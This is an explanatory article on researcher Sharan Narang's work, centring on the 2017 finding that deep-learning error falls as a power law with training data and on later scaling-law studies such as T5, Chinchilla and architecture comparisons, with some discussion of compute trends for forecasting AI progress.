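# Sharan Narang and the evidence that deep learning scales predictably

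## Narang's career and the ideas behind his work

Sharan Narang is a machine-learning researcher who has worked at the Chinese search company Baidu, at Google and at Meta. He was the second of nine authors on *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), an early large study of how a neural network's error falls as its training data grow. Forecasters of AI progress rely on such regularities because a curve that has held across many model sizes gives them some basis for predicting how well a larger model will perform. Narang later helped build several larger models: Google's T5 and PaLM, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.

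Sharan Narang's entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Sharan Narang*, begins in December 2015 with Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer from Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab. In June 2017 The Next Platform's *A Deep Learning Performance Lens for Low Precision Inference* described him as a "Baidu systems researcher" whose job was to make the company's models train and run faster. By October 2019 he was at Google. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) give a Google address for him in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5, and thank other members of Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group. In 2022 he was second author of the PaLM paper.

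Narang seems to have moved to Meta around the start of 2023. For April of that year, dblp lists one paper he wrote with his Google collaborators and another with people who were also his co-authors on the Llama 2 paper in July. In that paper's list of contributions, Cucurull, Goyal and colleagues put him under "Technical and Management Leadership", a separate heading from science and engineering leadership. He is also one of the many authors listed on the Llama 3 paper (2024), in the list reproduced by Mila, the Quebec AI institute. His papers therefore indicate that he was at Meta into 2024, but not where he has worked since. His patents don't show this either, because they come out years after the work. Patent Leaderboard's *Sharan Narang* dates one on "Predicting deep learning scaling", with his Baidu co-authors, to February 2023, more than five years after the paper on the same subject.

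### The basic terms

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The number of parameters is the model's size. Training means adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the loss, a numerical measure of the network's error. For a language model, the loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used in training.

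A low loss on the training examples means little by itself, because a network can partly memorize them. The more important measure is generalization error, which is how wrong the model is on examples outside its training set. A learning curve plots this error against the amount of training data.

The 2017 scaling paper is about learning curves that follow a power law, which means that multiplying the amount of training data by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by a fixed factor. The formula is error = a × D^(−b), where D is the amount of data, a is a constant and −b is the exponent. Suppose a speech recognizer gets 20% of words wrong after training on 1 million examples, and the exponent is −0.5. Quadrupling the data multiplies the error by 4^(−0.5), or one half, so the error falls to 10% at 4 million examples, 5% at 16 million and 2.5% at 64 million. On log-log axes, where each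 step is a multiplication, these points lie on a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

Small differences in the exponent greatly change how much data is needed to reduce error. Each halving of the error takes 16 times the data at an exponent of −0.25 and 1,024 times at −0.1. Knowing the exponent therefore helps someone decide whether to pay for a bigger training run.

### Efficiency work at Baidu

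In a March 2016 post on its blog, Narang's lab, Baidu Research, said it planned to improve speech recognition by scaling up its algorithms on larger datasets than anyone had used before. Under such a plan, accuracy depends largely on scale, and scaling up takes more computing time. Engineers working on computing time would have had good reason to want to predict accuracy too, although most of Narang's published work from these years deals with computing time.

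His first project of his own there was DeepBench, a set of speed tests for processors. Narang and his colleague Greg Diamos announced it on 26 September 2016, with results for three Nvidia chips and one from Intel. "Right now we are limited by computing performance," Diamos said in Baidu Research's *First Open Source Benchmarking Tool for Evaluating Deep Learning Performance* (2016). DeepBench times the basic operations of training, such as multiplying matrices and pooling results across many processors. In *DeepBench*, Narang (2016) explained that one speed figure per chip is not enough, because the same kind of matrix multiplication may be limited by the speed of arithmetic or of memory, depending on its size and the code.

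In June 2017 Narang and Diamos extended the tests to inference, the running of a trained network. They chose numerical precisions to suit each use. According to Open Source For You's *Baidu releases open source deep learning benchmark tool to measure inference*, the training tests used 16-bit multiplication and the inference tests used 8-bit, both with 32-bit addition.

Narang and Diamos (2017) acknowledged DeepBench's main limit in *An update to DeepBench with a focus on deep learning inference*: it does not measure the time to train an entire model. *BenchIP* (2017), which proposed a competing benchmark, argued that this made DeepBench unsuitable for judging chips, because a working object detector contains far more operations than DeepBench times. The criticism has some force because Narang had presented the tool at its launch as a way for organizations to find the best hardware. He was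 more careful in the 2017 interview with The Next Platform, where he said that memory needs and cost also determine which chip is right. The project has since become inactive, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dated its last change to April 2021.

#### Training with 16-bit numbers

The most lasting of the Baidu projects concerned the format in which a computer stores a network's numbers. The standard had been 32 bits per number. Using 16 halves the memory for each stored value, and recent chips can do 16-bit arithmetic several times faster. But 16-bit numbers have a narrow range. The largest is 65,504, and anything smaller in magnitude than 2^−24 (about 0.00000006) becomes zero. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, worked out with engineers from the chip maker Nvidia how to train in this format without losing accuracy. (Later authors usually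 cite the paper under Paulius Micikevicius of Nvidia, who shares equal credit with Narang.)

Training in 16 bits is difficult partly because each step makes very small corrections to the parameters. If a parameter is 1 and the correction is 0.0001, the sum rounds back to 1, because the next 16-bit number is about 1.001. Every later correction of that size is lost too. The remedy is to keep a master copy of all parameters in 32 bits, add the corrections there, and make a fresh 16-bit copy for the heavy arithmetic of each step. After ten such corrections, the master copy holds 1.001 and the 16-bit copy changes too. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recognizer without the master copy, its accuracy was 80% worse in relative terms. With the master copy, the results matched 32-bit training.

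The other main remedy, loss scaling, addresses gradients that are too small for 16 bits. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a given value in the network changed slightly, and many gradients are tiny. One of 2^−26, about 0.000000015, becomes zero in 16 bits. If the training program multiplies the loss by 8 before computing the gradients, then by the chain rule of calculus every gradient also becomes 8 times larger. This one becomes 2^−23, which 16 bits can hold. The program divides the gradients by 8 again before it corrects the master copy. An object detector called SSD failed to train without scaling. With a factor of 8, which preserves gradients between 2^−27 and 2^−24, it scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in full 32-bit training.

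A third, smaller measure was to multiply in 16 bits but add up the products in 32. With these measures, six image classifiers either fell short of their 32-bit accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points or slightly exceeded it, and total memory use roughly halved. On Nvidia's newest chips at the time, single operations limited by arithmetic or memory traffic ran two to six times faster. The paper gives no speed-up for training a whole network, which its authors left to future work.

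Both main remedies are still in textbooks, though one is falling out of use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches the full method, then notes that a newer 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers the same range as 32-bit numbers and so needs no loss scaling. But bfloat16 has larger gaps between the numbers it can represent, which makes the rounding problem worse, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends the 32-bit master copy, especially for long training runs.

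#### Removing parameters during training

Narang also tried making networks smaller. In *Exploring Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Narang, Elsen and colleagues (2017) set most of the parameters in recurrent networks to zero during training. These networks process a sequence, such as speech, one step at a time. Every 100 training steps, the program raises a threshold and zeroes every parameter whose magnitude is below it. This pruning begins in the second pass through the data, speeds up a quarter of the way through training and stops at the halfway point, which gives the remaining parameters time to adjust. A zeroed parameter can return if later updates raise its magnitude above the threshold.

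The test case was Deep Speech 2, trained on 2,100 hours of English. Error here is the percentage of characters the network gets wrong.

| Network | Parameters | Character error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1,760 units per layer) | 67 million | 10.67% |
| Baseline, pruned | 8.3 million | 12.88% |
| Small network (704 units), unpruned | 11.6 million | 14.50% |
| Large network (2,560 units), unpruned | 141 million | 9.43% |
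| Large network, pruned | 11.1 million | 10.59% |
| Largest network (3,072 units), pruned | 16.7 million | 10.25% |

Pruning the baseline to an eighth of its size raised its error by about a fifth. Of two networks with about 11 million parameters, the one pruned from a larger network made far fewer mistakes than the one that was small from the start. It also slightly outperformed the unpruned baseline, which is six times its size. Gradual pruning worked better than pruning all at once, which left an error of 13.27% at best and 26.33% when done late in training.

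Pruning improved speed less than it reduced size. Removing 95% of the parameters should have made the central matrix operation about 20 times faster, but with the software of the time, the baseline's layers sped up by a factor of only 2.8. The largest layers, at the same sparsity, ran only 1.16 times as fast as the unpruned baseline's. *Sparse Persistent RNNs* (2018) argued that showing a large pruned network beats a small full one required measuring accuracy and speed together. The paper did this with better code, and the pruned networks had the lowest error when the time limit was tight. Its timings used random patterns of zeros instead of those from Narang's trained networks.

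This kind of pruning mostly helps people run a finished model, for instance on a phone. It does little to help with training, because the full-sized network has to be in memory for much of that process. The 16-bit work did help with training. Narang told The Next Platform that it let the lab train the same models on half as many GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic, though he doubted that training would go below 16 bits soon. He said one of Baidu's research goals was to build the biggest model it could, "but we are still limited by hardware." The scaling paper appeared five months later.

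### T5 and four times the compute

At Google, Narang joined the T5 project, which addressed size more directly. T5 is a family of language models built on the Transformer, the network design that had by then largely replaced recurrent networks in language work. Raffel and colleagues framed every task as taking in text and producing text. For translation, they gave the model "translate English to German: That is good." and trained it to produce "Das ist gut." For classification, the model writes the name of the category, and when the answer is a number, it writes the number. The same model and loss can then be used for every task, which makes it much easier to compare ways of training.

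The most relevant comparison here starts with a model of 220 million parameters and tests how best to use four times its training compute. The options were to train for longer, process more examples at each step (a larger batch), use a larger model, or train four models separately and average their predictions (ensembling). Raffel and colleagues also tried an ensemble that needs less compute because its members share the long general phase of training and differ only in the final, task-specific phase (fine-tuning). GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tests, SQuAD tests question answering, and CNN/DM tests the summarizing of news articles. The last three columns show translation from English, and higher scores are better throughout.

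| Use of compute | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | CNN/DM | German | French | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 19.24 | 26.98 | 39.82 | 27.65 |
| 4× training steps | 85.33 | 74.72 | 82.45 | 19.33 | 27.08 | 40.66 | 27.93 |
| 4× batch | 84.60 | 74.64 | 82.52 | 19.42 | 27.07 | 40.60 | 27.84 |
| 2× size, 2× steps | 86.18 | 77.18 | 84.18 | 19.66 | 27.52 | 41.03 | 28.19 |
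| 4× size | 85.91 | 78.04 | 83.86 | 19.73 | 27.47 | 40.71 | 28.10 |
| Ensemble of 4 | 84.77 | 71.74 | 83.09 | 20.10 | 28.05 | 40.53 | 28.57 |
| Ensemble, fine-tuning only | 84.05 | 71.55 | 82.36 | 19.57 | 27.55 | 40.22 | 28.09 |

Every option helped. A larger model generally did better than longer training alone, and putting all the extra compute into size worked about as well as splitting it evenly between size and more training steps. Ensembling gave the best scores on summarization and on two of the three translation tasks, but almost no improvement on SuperGLUE. The scores don't account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards, which is higher on every run for a larger model or an ensemble of four, while longer training adds compute only once.

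This is a single fourfold step from one starting point, which is too little to fit a curve to. The finished T5 models provide more points. They had about 60 million, 220 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and scored 63.3, 76.2, 82.3, 86.4 and 88.9 on SuperGLUE, where people score 89.8. Each model is a little under four times the size of the one before. The four steps up in size reduced the distance to a perfect score by about 35%, 26%, 23% and 18%. If that distance had followed a power law in model size, the reductions would have been about equal. Five scores on one test do not prove much, particularly as people fall short of 100 too, but they are a reason not to assume that test scores scale as predictably as loss does.

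T5's gains also came from better choices about how to train. Raffel and colleagues trained their original 220-million-parameter model on as much text as the finished T5 model of the same size, and it still scored lower on all seven measures (73.90 against 75.64 on SuperGLUE). Even the 11-billion-parameter model did not reach the best existing results on translation.

Narang played a supporting role in T5. The paper credits him with some of the datasets and the code that prepared them, with preliminary experiments, and with co-leading the public release of the code. Colin Raffel ran the four-times-compute comparison. The introduction links T5 to Narang's earlier work by citing the 2017 scaling paper first in a list of evidence that larger models trained on more data tend to do better.

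## The 2017 finding that error falls predictably with more data

Baidu wanted a dependable way to make its products more accurate. Its research lab wrote in its announcement of the study, republished by ETF Trends, that the search for better network designs "often depends on epiphany". Collecting data and buying computing power are easier to plan, if the lab can predict how much they will improve accuracy. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error changes with more data in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time across many chips, and the longest run took six weeks.

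### How the study worked

For each task, the researchers chose a network design with leading published results and a training set that would still be useful after shrinking a hundredfold or more. They then followed the same steps each time:

1. Shuffle the training set, so that any part of it resembles the whole.
2. Cut it into subsets, or shards, each about twice as large as the one before (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), over two to three orders of magnitude. Keep a separate validation set that shares no examples with any shard.
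3. On the smallest shard, train many versions of the network with different numbers of layers and units, and keep the one with the lowest validation error.
4. For the next shard, estimate how much larger the best network should be, train candidates around that size and keep the best again. In most cases this search also covered training settings such as the learning rate, which is the size of each correction to the parameters.
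5. Plot the best error on each shard against the shard's size, and fit a power law, which the paper writes as error = α × m^β, with m for the amount of data and β for the exponent.

The fourth step is needed because a network of fixed size eventually stops improving. A speech recognizer with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed near the trend for longer. Picking the best size for each shard gives one long curve instead of several short ones that flatten out.

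### The exponents

In the table below, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks are two kinds of recurrent network, and ResNets are networks for images. The last column is calculated from the exponent β. If multiplying the data by k halves the error, then k^β = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/|β|).

| Task | Network | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | LSTM with attention | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times |
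| Word language model | LSTM | Loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Word language model | Recurrent highway network | Loss | −0.070 | 20,000 times |
| Character language model | Recurrent highway network | Loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Image classification | ResNet | Wrong category | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Image classification | ResNet | Loss | −0.350 | 7 times |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
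| Speech recognition | Attention model | Wrong characters | −0.296 | 10 times |

These multiples ignore irreducible error, the part that no amount of data removes. This matters most for the word models, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, and halving the 2017 loss may be impossible. A 10% reduction is more realistic, and at an exponent of −0.066 it takes about five times the data. Long extrapolations are also very sensitive to the exponent. In the two word-model rows, a difference of 0.004 cuts the data needed to halve the loss by nearly half.

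Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that halving the error takes four times or twice the data. Estimating a coin's bias by counting heads illustrates the −0.5 case, because the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips. Hestness and colleagues proved this case in an appendix, but their networks' error fell more slowly as the data grew. Their closest match to the theory's assumptions was a pair of translation models of fixed size, which gave exponents of −0.360 and −0.300 after the researchers added a constant to the formula for the level of error at which each model runs out of capacity.

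The exponents in the table depend partly on how one counts mistakes, so they are not a reliable ranking of how hard the tasks are. When Hestness and colleagues scored the same image classifiers by whether the right category was among their top five guesses, the exponent was −0.488, close to the theoretical −0.5. They also warned against comparing exponents for loss directly with exponents for classification error.

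### Where the straight line begins and ends

Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. In the first, a model has so little data that it can only guess. Their image classifiers chose among 1,000 categories and were wrong about 99.9% of the time when trained on fewer than about 25 images per category. In the second, the power-law region, each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error, about 19% for images and 4.5% for word models. In the third, the curve flattens towards the irreducible error, whose causes include ambiguous inputs and mislabeled data.

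The researchers saw this floor in toy problems but never reached it in a real application, so their curves can't show how low speech or language error could eventually go. Villalobos (2023) reviewed dozens of scaling papers in *Scaling laws literature review* and concluded that a basic power law describes the middle region of the curve well but not the transitions on either side.

Even within the middle region, results on large shards tended to drift above the line, starting at about 10% of the Billion Word corpus for the word models and 2% for the character models. Hestness and colleagues responded by searching harder for good training settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. The tuned word models finished on the line or just above it. The extra tuning was reasonable, since a lower validation error is a real improvement however it is achieved. But they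 tuned hardest where results missed the trend, which probably made the curves look straighter than equal tuning on every shard would have.

Each curve is also fitted to only roughly eight to eleven points, because each shard is double the size of the last and the shards span two to three orders of magnitude. Some of those points may fall in the guessing region. The translation exponent is partly a projection, and the researchers often ran out of GPU memory when they tried to train the largest models on the largest shards.

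A second regularity concerned model size. The best number of parameters also followed a power law, but grew more slowly than the data. Ten times the data called for about five times the parameters in most of the word models, and a little under four times in the image classifiers. For character models the answer depended on the optimizer, the rule for correcting the parameters: six times with one and eight with another. Costs still rise quickly, because every example has to pass through the larger network. For a word model, ten times the data means roughly fifty times the training compute, in return for a 14% lower loss. (The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 recommended growing data and parameters in equal proportion, but they answer a different question, namely how to spend a fixed amount of compute.)

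### Whether a better architecture steepens the curve

The paper's boldest claim is that changing a network's architecture or optimizer lowers the learning curve without making it steeper. For character models, the optimizer Adam gave a loss about 5% lower than the simpler method it replaced, with nearly the same slope. At that slope, a 5% improvement is equivalent to having 1.7 times as much data, at any dataset size. The benefit of a steeper curve would grow with each doubling of the data. If slopes never change, researchers can save compute by comparing designs on small datasets and expect the best one to stay ahead on larger ones, as Hestness and colleagues suggested.

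Their evidence for this was good but narrow. Word models built from two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had almost the same exponent. Two quite different speech recognizers also had almost the same exponent as each other. But all of these were recurrent networks. The team tried only one basic design for translation and one family of image models, and no Transformers.

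At Google, Narang returned to studying model architecture. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published variants of the Transformer in the code behind T5. (Narang was the contact author, and later researchers usually cite the paper under his name.) They compared each variant with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. They used the same training settings throughout and, where possible, kept either the parameter count or the number of operations roughly equal. They trained each model on web text for 524,288 steps, then tested it on language understanding, summarizing and question answering. They tested translation in a separate set of runs.

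Most of the variants did not help. The standard model reached a loss of 1.838. SwiGLU, which changes a simple function inside each layer, lowered this to 1.789 at the same size and speed. The Switch Transformer reached 1.758, but with five times the parameters, only some of which it uses for each token. The Evolved Transformer, which was designed by automated search, reached 1.863, slightly worse than the standard model. The Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly, did much worse, with a loss of 2.053.

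Fixed settings could be unfair to designs that need their own, so Fedus and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the first attempt, and neither matched the standard model. In case the code was faulty, they also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. The six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.

The 2021 study used essentially one model size, so it can detect shifts in the curve but not changes in its slope. It showed that even useful shifts are uncommon. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested 20 newer modifications and found much the same. Only two passed a strict statistical test at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of those broke down during training at 3 billion in all three runs, so results from small tests may not hold for larger models.

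*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), which Narang co-wrote a year later, gives better evidence about slopes. It covers more than 100 trained models of between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, across ten architectures. It fits a line to performance against compute for each architecture, and a higher slope means faster improvement.

| Architecture | Main change from the standard Transformer | Slope for loss | Slope for task scores |
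|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GLU-Transformer | Gated units inside each layer | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Evolved Transformer | Layout found by automated search | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolution | Local filters in place of attention | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | A learned mixing of tokens in place of attention in the encoder | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer | A cheaper approximation of attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |
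| ALBERT | The same parameters in every layer | 0.08 | −0.12 |

A Transformer uses attention to relate each token to the others, and the designs that replaced or approximated attention scaled badly. Roughly tripling the compute lowered the Transformer's loss from 1.75 to 1.61, but the Performer's only from 2.23 to 2.16. Rankings also changed with size. The smallest Evolved Transformer had a slightly lower loss than the smallest standard one (2.45 against 2.47), while the largest had a higher loss (1.55 against 1.49) despite using more compute.

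The two papers measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily refute the 2017 claim. Hestness and colleagues increased the data and chose the best model size for each amount. Tay and colleagues made the models larger and trained them all for the same number of steps, so their slopes mostly reflect how well each design uses extra parameters. A design could use extra parameters poorly and still learn from additional data at the normal rate. The slopes also come from few model sizes, as few as three in the main results for ALBERT, and Tay's team advised readers to discount the largest Switch Transformer, which it had scaled up badly.

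The 2022 results weaken the practical advice that came with the claim more than the claim itself. A company choosing an architecture will usually enlarge the model along with the data, and Tay and colleagues showed that an architecture that leads at small scale can lose that lead as the model grows. Designs close to the standard Transformer had fairly similar slopes, so a small test of a minor change is probably still informative. Tay and colleagues advised caution about using a design that drastically changes attention in an expensive run.

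### What sets the exponent

Hestness and colleagues suspected that the exponent depends on the task or its data, because it varied between tasks but hardly at all between architectures. Many later theories start from the same idea. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an informal version, which he called "pure speculation", on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He suggested that language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, and that larger networks capture more of the tail. If the tail thins out smoothly, performance should improve smoothly.

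*Effective Frontiers* (2026) turns a similar idea into a formula. It predicts an exponent of −(*a* − 1)/*a*, where *a* describes how quickly patterns become rare. When *a* was 1.5, the predicted exponent was −0.333 and the measured one was −0.340. Across five values of *a*, the predictions were off by about 0.015 on average.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted exponents for real collections of text. They argue that words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and that a model can learn such a relation only if it stands out from the random noise in the training sample. That noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so more data lets the model use words further back to predict what comes next with less uncertainty.

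Both effects can be measured. In TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, the correlation between tokens falls with distance at an exponent of −0.88, and uncertainty falls with context length at an exponent of −0.325. If the data grow a hundredfold, the noise falls to a tenth, so the usable context becomes about 14 times longer and the part of the loss above the floor drops to about 43% of what it was. In general, that part of the loss falls with the amount of data at an exponent of −0.325/(2 × 0.88), or −0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the same calculation gives −0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on both collections, and the learning curves were consistent with these predictions, although no part of the formula had been fitted to the curves.

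That strongly supports the 2017 suspicion, at least on a small scale. The usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens. They also suggest that many deep architectures may share an exponent and differ only in the constant, while shallow networks would do worse. If so, the 2017 claim about architecture would still hold, but only for a class of networks.

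Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, disagree about the role of data, arguing that details of the data and architecture change only the constants and that the exponent for today's language models is always about −1/3. They attribute this exponent to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the model's predictions sharpen, softmax shrinks the corrections to its parameters, which slows learning at a fixed rate. As support, they cite the Chinchilla models, whose data exponent was −0.28 in the original paper and −0.37 in a later refit.

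Liu and Gore's exponent of −1/3 can be consistent with the −0.066 that Hestness and colleagues found for words, because Liu and Gore subtract the irreducible loss first. If the loss is 4, of which 3 is irreducible, an exponent of −1/3 means that eight times the data halves the remaining 1, so the total falls to 3.5. Fitting the total without subtracting the irreducible loss would give an exponent of −0.064. The next eightfold increase would reduce the loss only to 3.25, for an apparent exponent of −0.036, so the line should bend upwards over the 400-fold range of the word-model shards. Hestness and colleagues did see an upward drift on their largest shards, which they attributed to poor training settings. Retuning removed much of it, which supports their explanation, but the irreducible loss could account for some of the rest.

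Liu and Gore's idea is harder to reconcile with the two different exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and observed. But the experiments differ, because Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by the amount of text, whereas Liu and Gore consider training in which every step uses new text, and they think the number of steps is what really matters. For their main fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the constants. This is a fairly weak test, though they report that fits with free exponents also work well. They present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more checking.

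Other work gives reasons to doubt that one exponent fits every case. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) finds the same set of laws across architectures and datasets, but with exponents that depend on the details. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that how researchers prepare the data can also change the exponent, and that the power law itself may be an artifact of fitting too few alternative forms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats the cause of the exponent as an open question. For now, anyone who needs the exponent for a new kind of model or dataset has to measure it, as Hestness and colleagues did.

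### Who found it first

Others had found power-law learning curves before Hestness and colleagues, who credited Michele Banko and Eric Brill. In 2001, Banko and Brill used growing parts of a billion-word corpus to train programs to choose between easily confused words. Their method was similar, and the error appears to follow a power law. Hestness and colleagues also cited the Deep Speech 2 paper, which Narang and Amodei both worked on and which showed a power-law improvement with more audio for a model of fixed size. Hestness and colleagues claimed their work was new in its range, since it covered several tasks and architectures and measured both error and the best model size.

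Amodei's recollections go back further, to his time at Baidu, which he joined in late 2014. He noticed there that the company's speech models improved with more data, more layers and longer training. "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," he told the Lex Fridman Podcast. He was an early believer in scaling, but the 2017 team made the systematic measurements. In the same interview he said that he and his colleagues "first showed it for language" in early 2020, referring to the OpenAI scaling laws. Hestness and colleagues had published learning curves for language models more than two years earlier, though their curves covered data and they did not have the OpenAI paper's law for training compute.

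The version of Villalobos's *Scaling laws literature review* on the forum LessWrong says that the modern study of scaling laws "arguably started" with the 2017 paper. That seems fair, if "modern" means measuring deep networks across many tasks. The team's patent on predicting scaling, number 11593655 in Patent Leaderboard's listing, came out in 2023, too long after the paper to be evidence of who had the idea first.

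## From falling error to forecasts of AI progress

A learning curve has no dates on it. To get from the 2017 result to a year in which AI will be able to do some kind of work, a forecaster has to assume four more things:

1. The curve continues beyond the range that anyone has measured.
2. Training compute keeps growing at a steady rate.
3. A lower loss brings predictable abilities.
4. Those abilities depend mainly on the compute spent on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

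### The 2019 projections

Three of Narang's co-authors, working without him, were the first to use the curves this way. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos chose a target error for each task, partly by asking experts, and used the 2017 power laws to calculate how much data it would take to reach it. For word models, the target was to reduce the loss from 3.37 to 2.48, a factor of 1.36. With an exponent of −0.066, that takes 1.36^(1/0.066), or about 100, times as much data. The last column below shows how long one pass through that data would take on a single chip of the time.

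| Task | Error in 2019 | Target | More data | Larger model | One pass, one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word models (loss per word) | 3.37 | 2.48 | 100× | 23× | 84 years |
| Character models (bits per character) | 1.30 | 0.70 | 971× | 456× | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750× | 90× | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% | 4% | 33× | 6.6× | 93 days |
| Image classification | 19.4% | 5% | 81× | 12× | 84 days |

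The language targets are the weakest part. Hestness and colleagues set them near the estimated entropy of English, which is the irreducible loss, but used a formula that omits irreducible loss. Those models therefore probably needed more data than the formula predicted.

Language models soon passed the size projected in the 2019 paper. The projected word model had 23.8 billion parameters and 77 billion words of training text, and the paper estimated that 2,048 chips could process that text once in about a week, after some savings in the design. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The projection was a better guide to size than to architecture, since GPT-3 was a Transformer and the paper had urged chip makers to prepare for large recurrent networks.

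### Whether the curve continues

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the evidence to Transformers and added a scaling law for compute. Loss fell as a power law in each quantity, with exponents of −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for efficiently allocated compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, compared with two to three for the 2017 learning curves.

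Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their own formulas would contradict each other. They recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, so data would grow only as compute to the power of about 0.26. With data growing that slowly, the loss could fall no faster than compute to the power of about −0.03 under their data law, but their compute law predicted −0.05. The two curves crossed near 10^12 parameters and 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, so the laws had to fail at or before that point.

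Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that the recommendation was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's team would multiply each by about 3.2.

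They traced the difference partly to the learning rate, which normally shrinks over a training run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run. Partway through a long run, before the learning rate has come down, the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop at that point. Kaplan's team also used much smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as

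L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite training. They tested their advice with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to be 63.4% in June 2023, more than a year later.

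The correction also removes most of the conflict between Kaplan's data and compute laws. If data grow as the square root of compute, the data law gives an exponent of about −0.048 in compute, nearly the same as the compute law's −0.050. Developers have since trained models with far more than 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, and the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 were still falling. Both companies plotted loss against time, so their charts include the effect of better methods as well as scale.

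One of Chinchilla's three methods put an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, a range that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found implausibly narrow. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under three readings of the counts, and each time the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio would have changed if the counts had been off by a fixed amount, as happens when someone leaves out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, or if the error had grown with model size. The refits are good evidence that the original analysis was sound, but they reuse the 2022 runs, so they can't show that the ratio holds for models a thousand times more expensive.

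### Whether compute keeps growing

Kaplan's exponent implies that loss falls by about 8% in a year if compute grows fivefold, and by about 4.5% if it grows 2.5-fold.

Historical data support the faster rate. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Most of that growth came from higher spending. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $150 billion in four years.

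In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) made this objection early, concluding that progress "along current lines" would soon become unaffordable. They compared the compute and accuracy of published models across 1,058 papers and extended the trends. They estimated that cutting the error on ImageNet, a standard image test, from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion.

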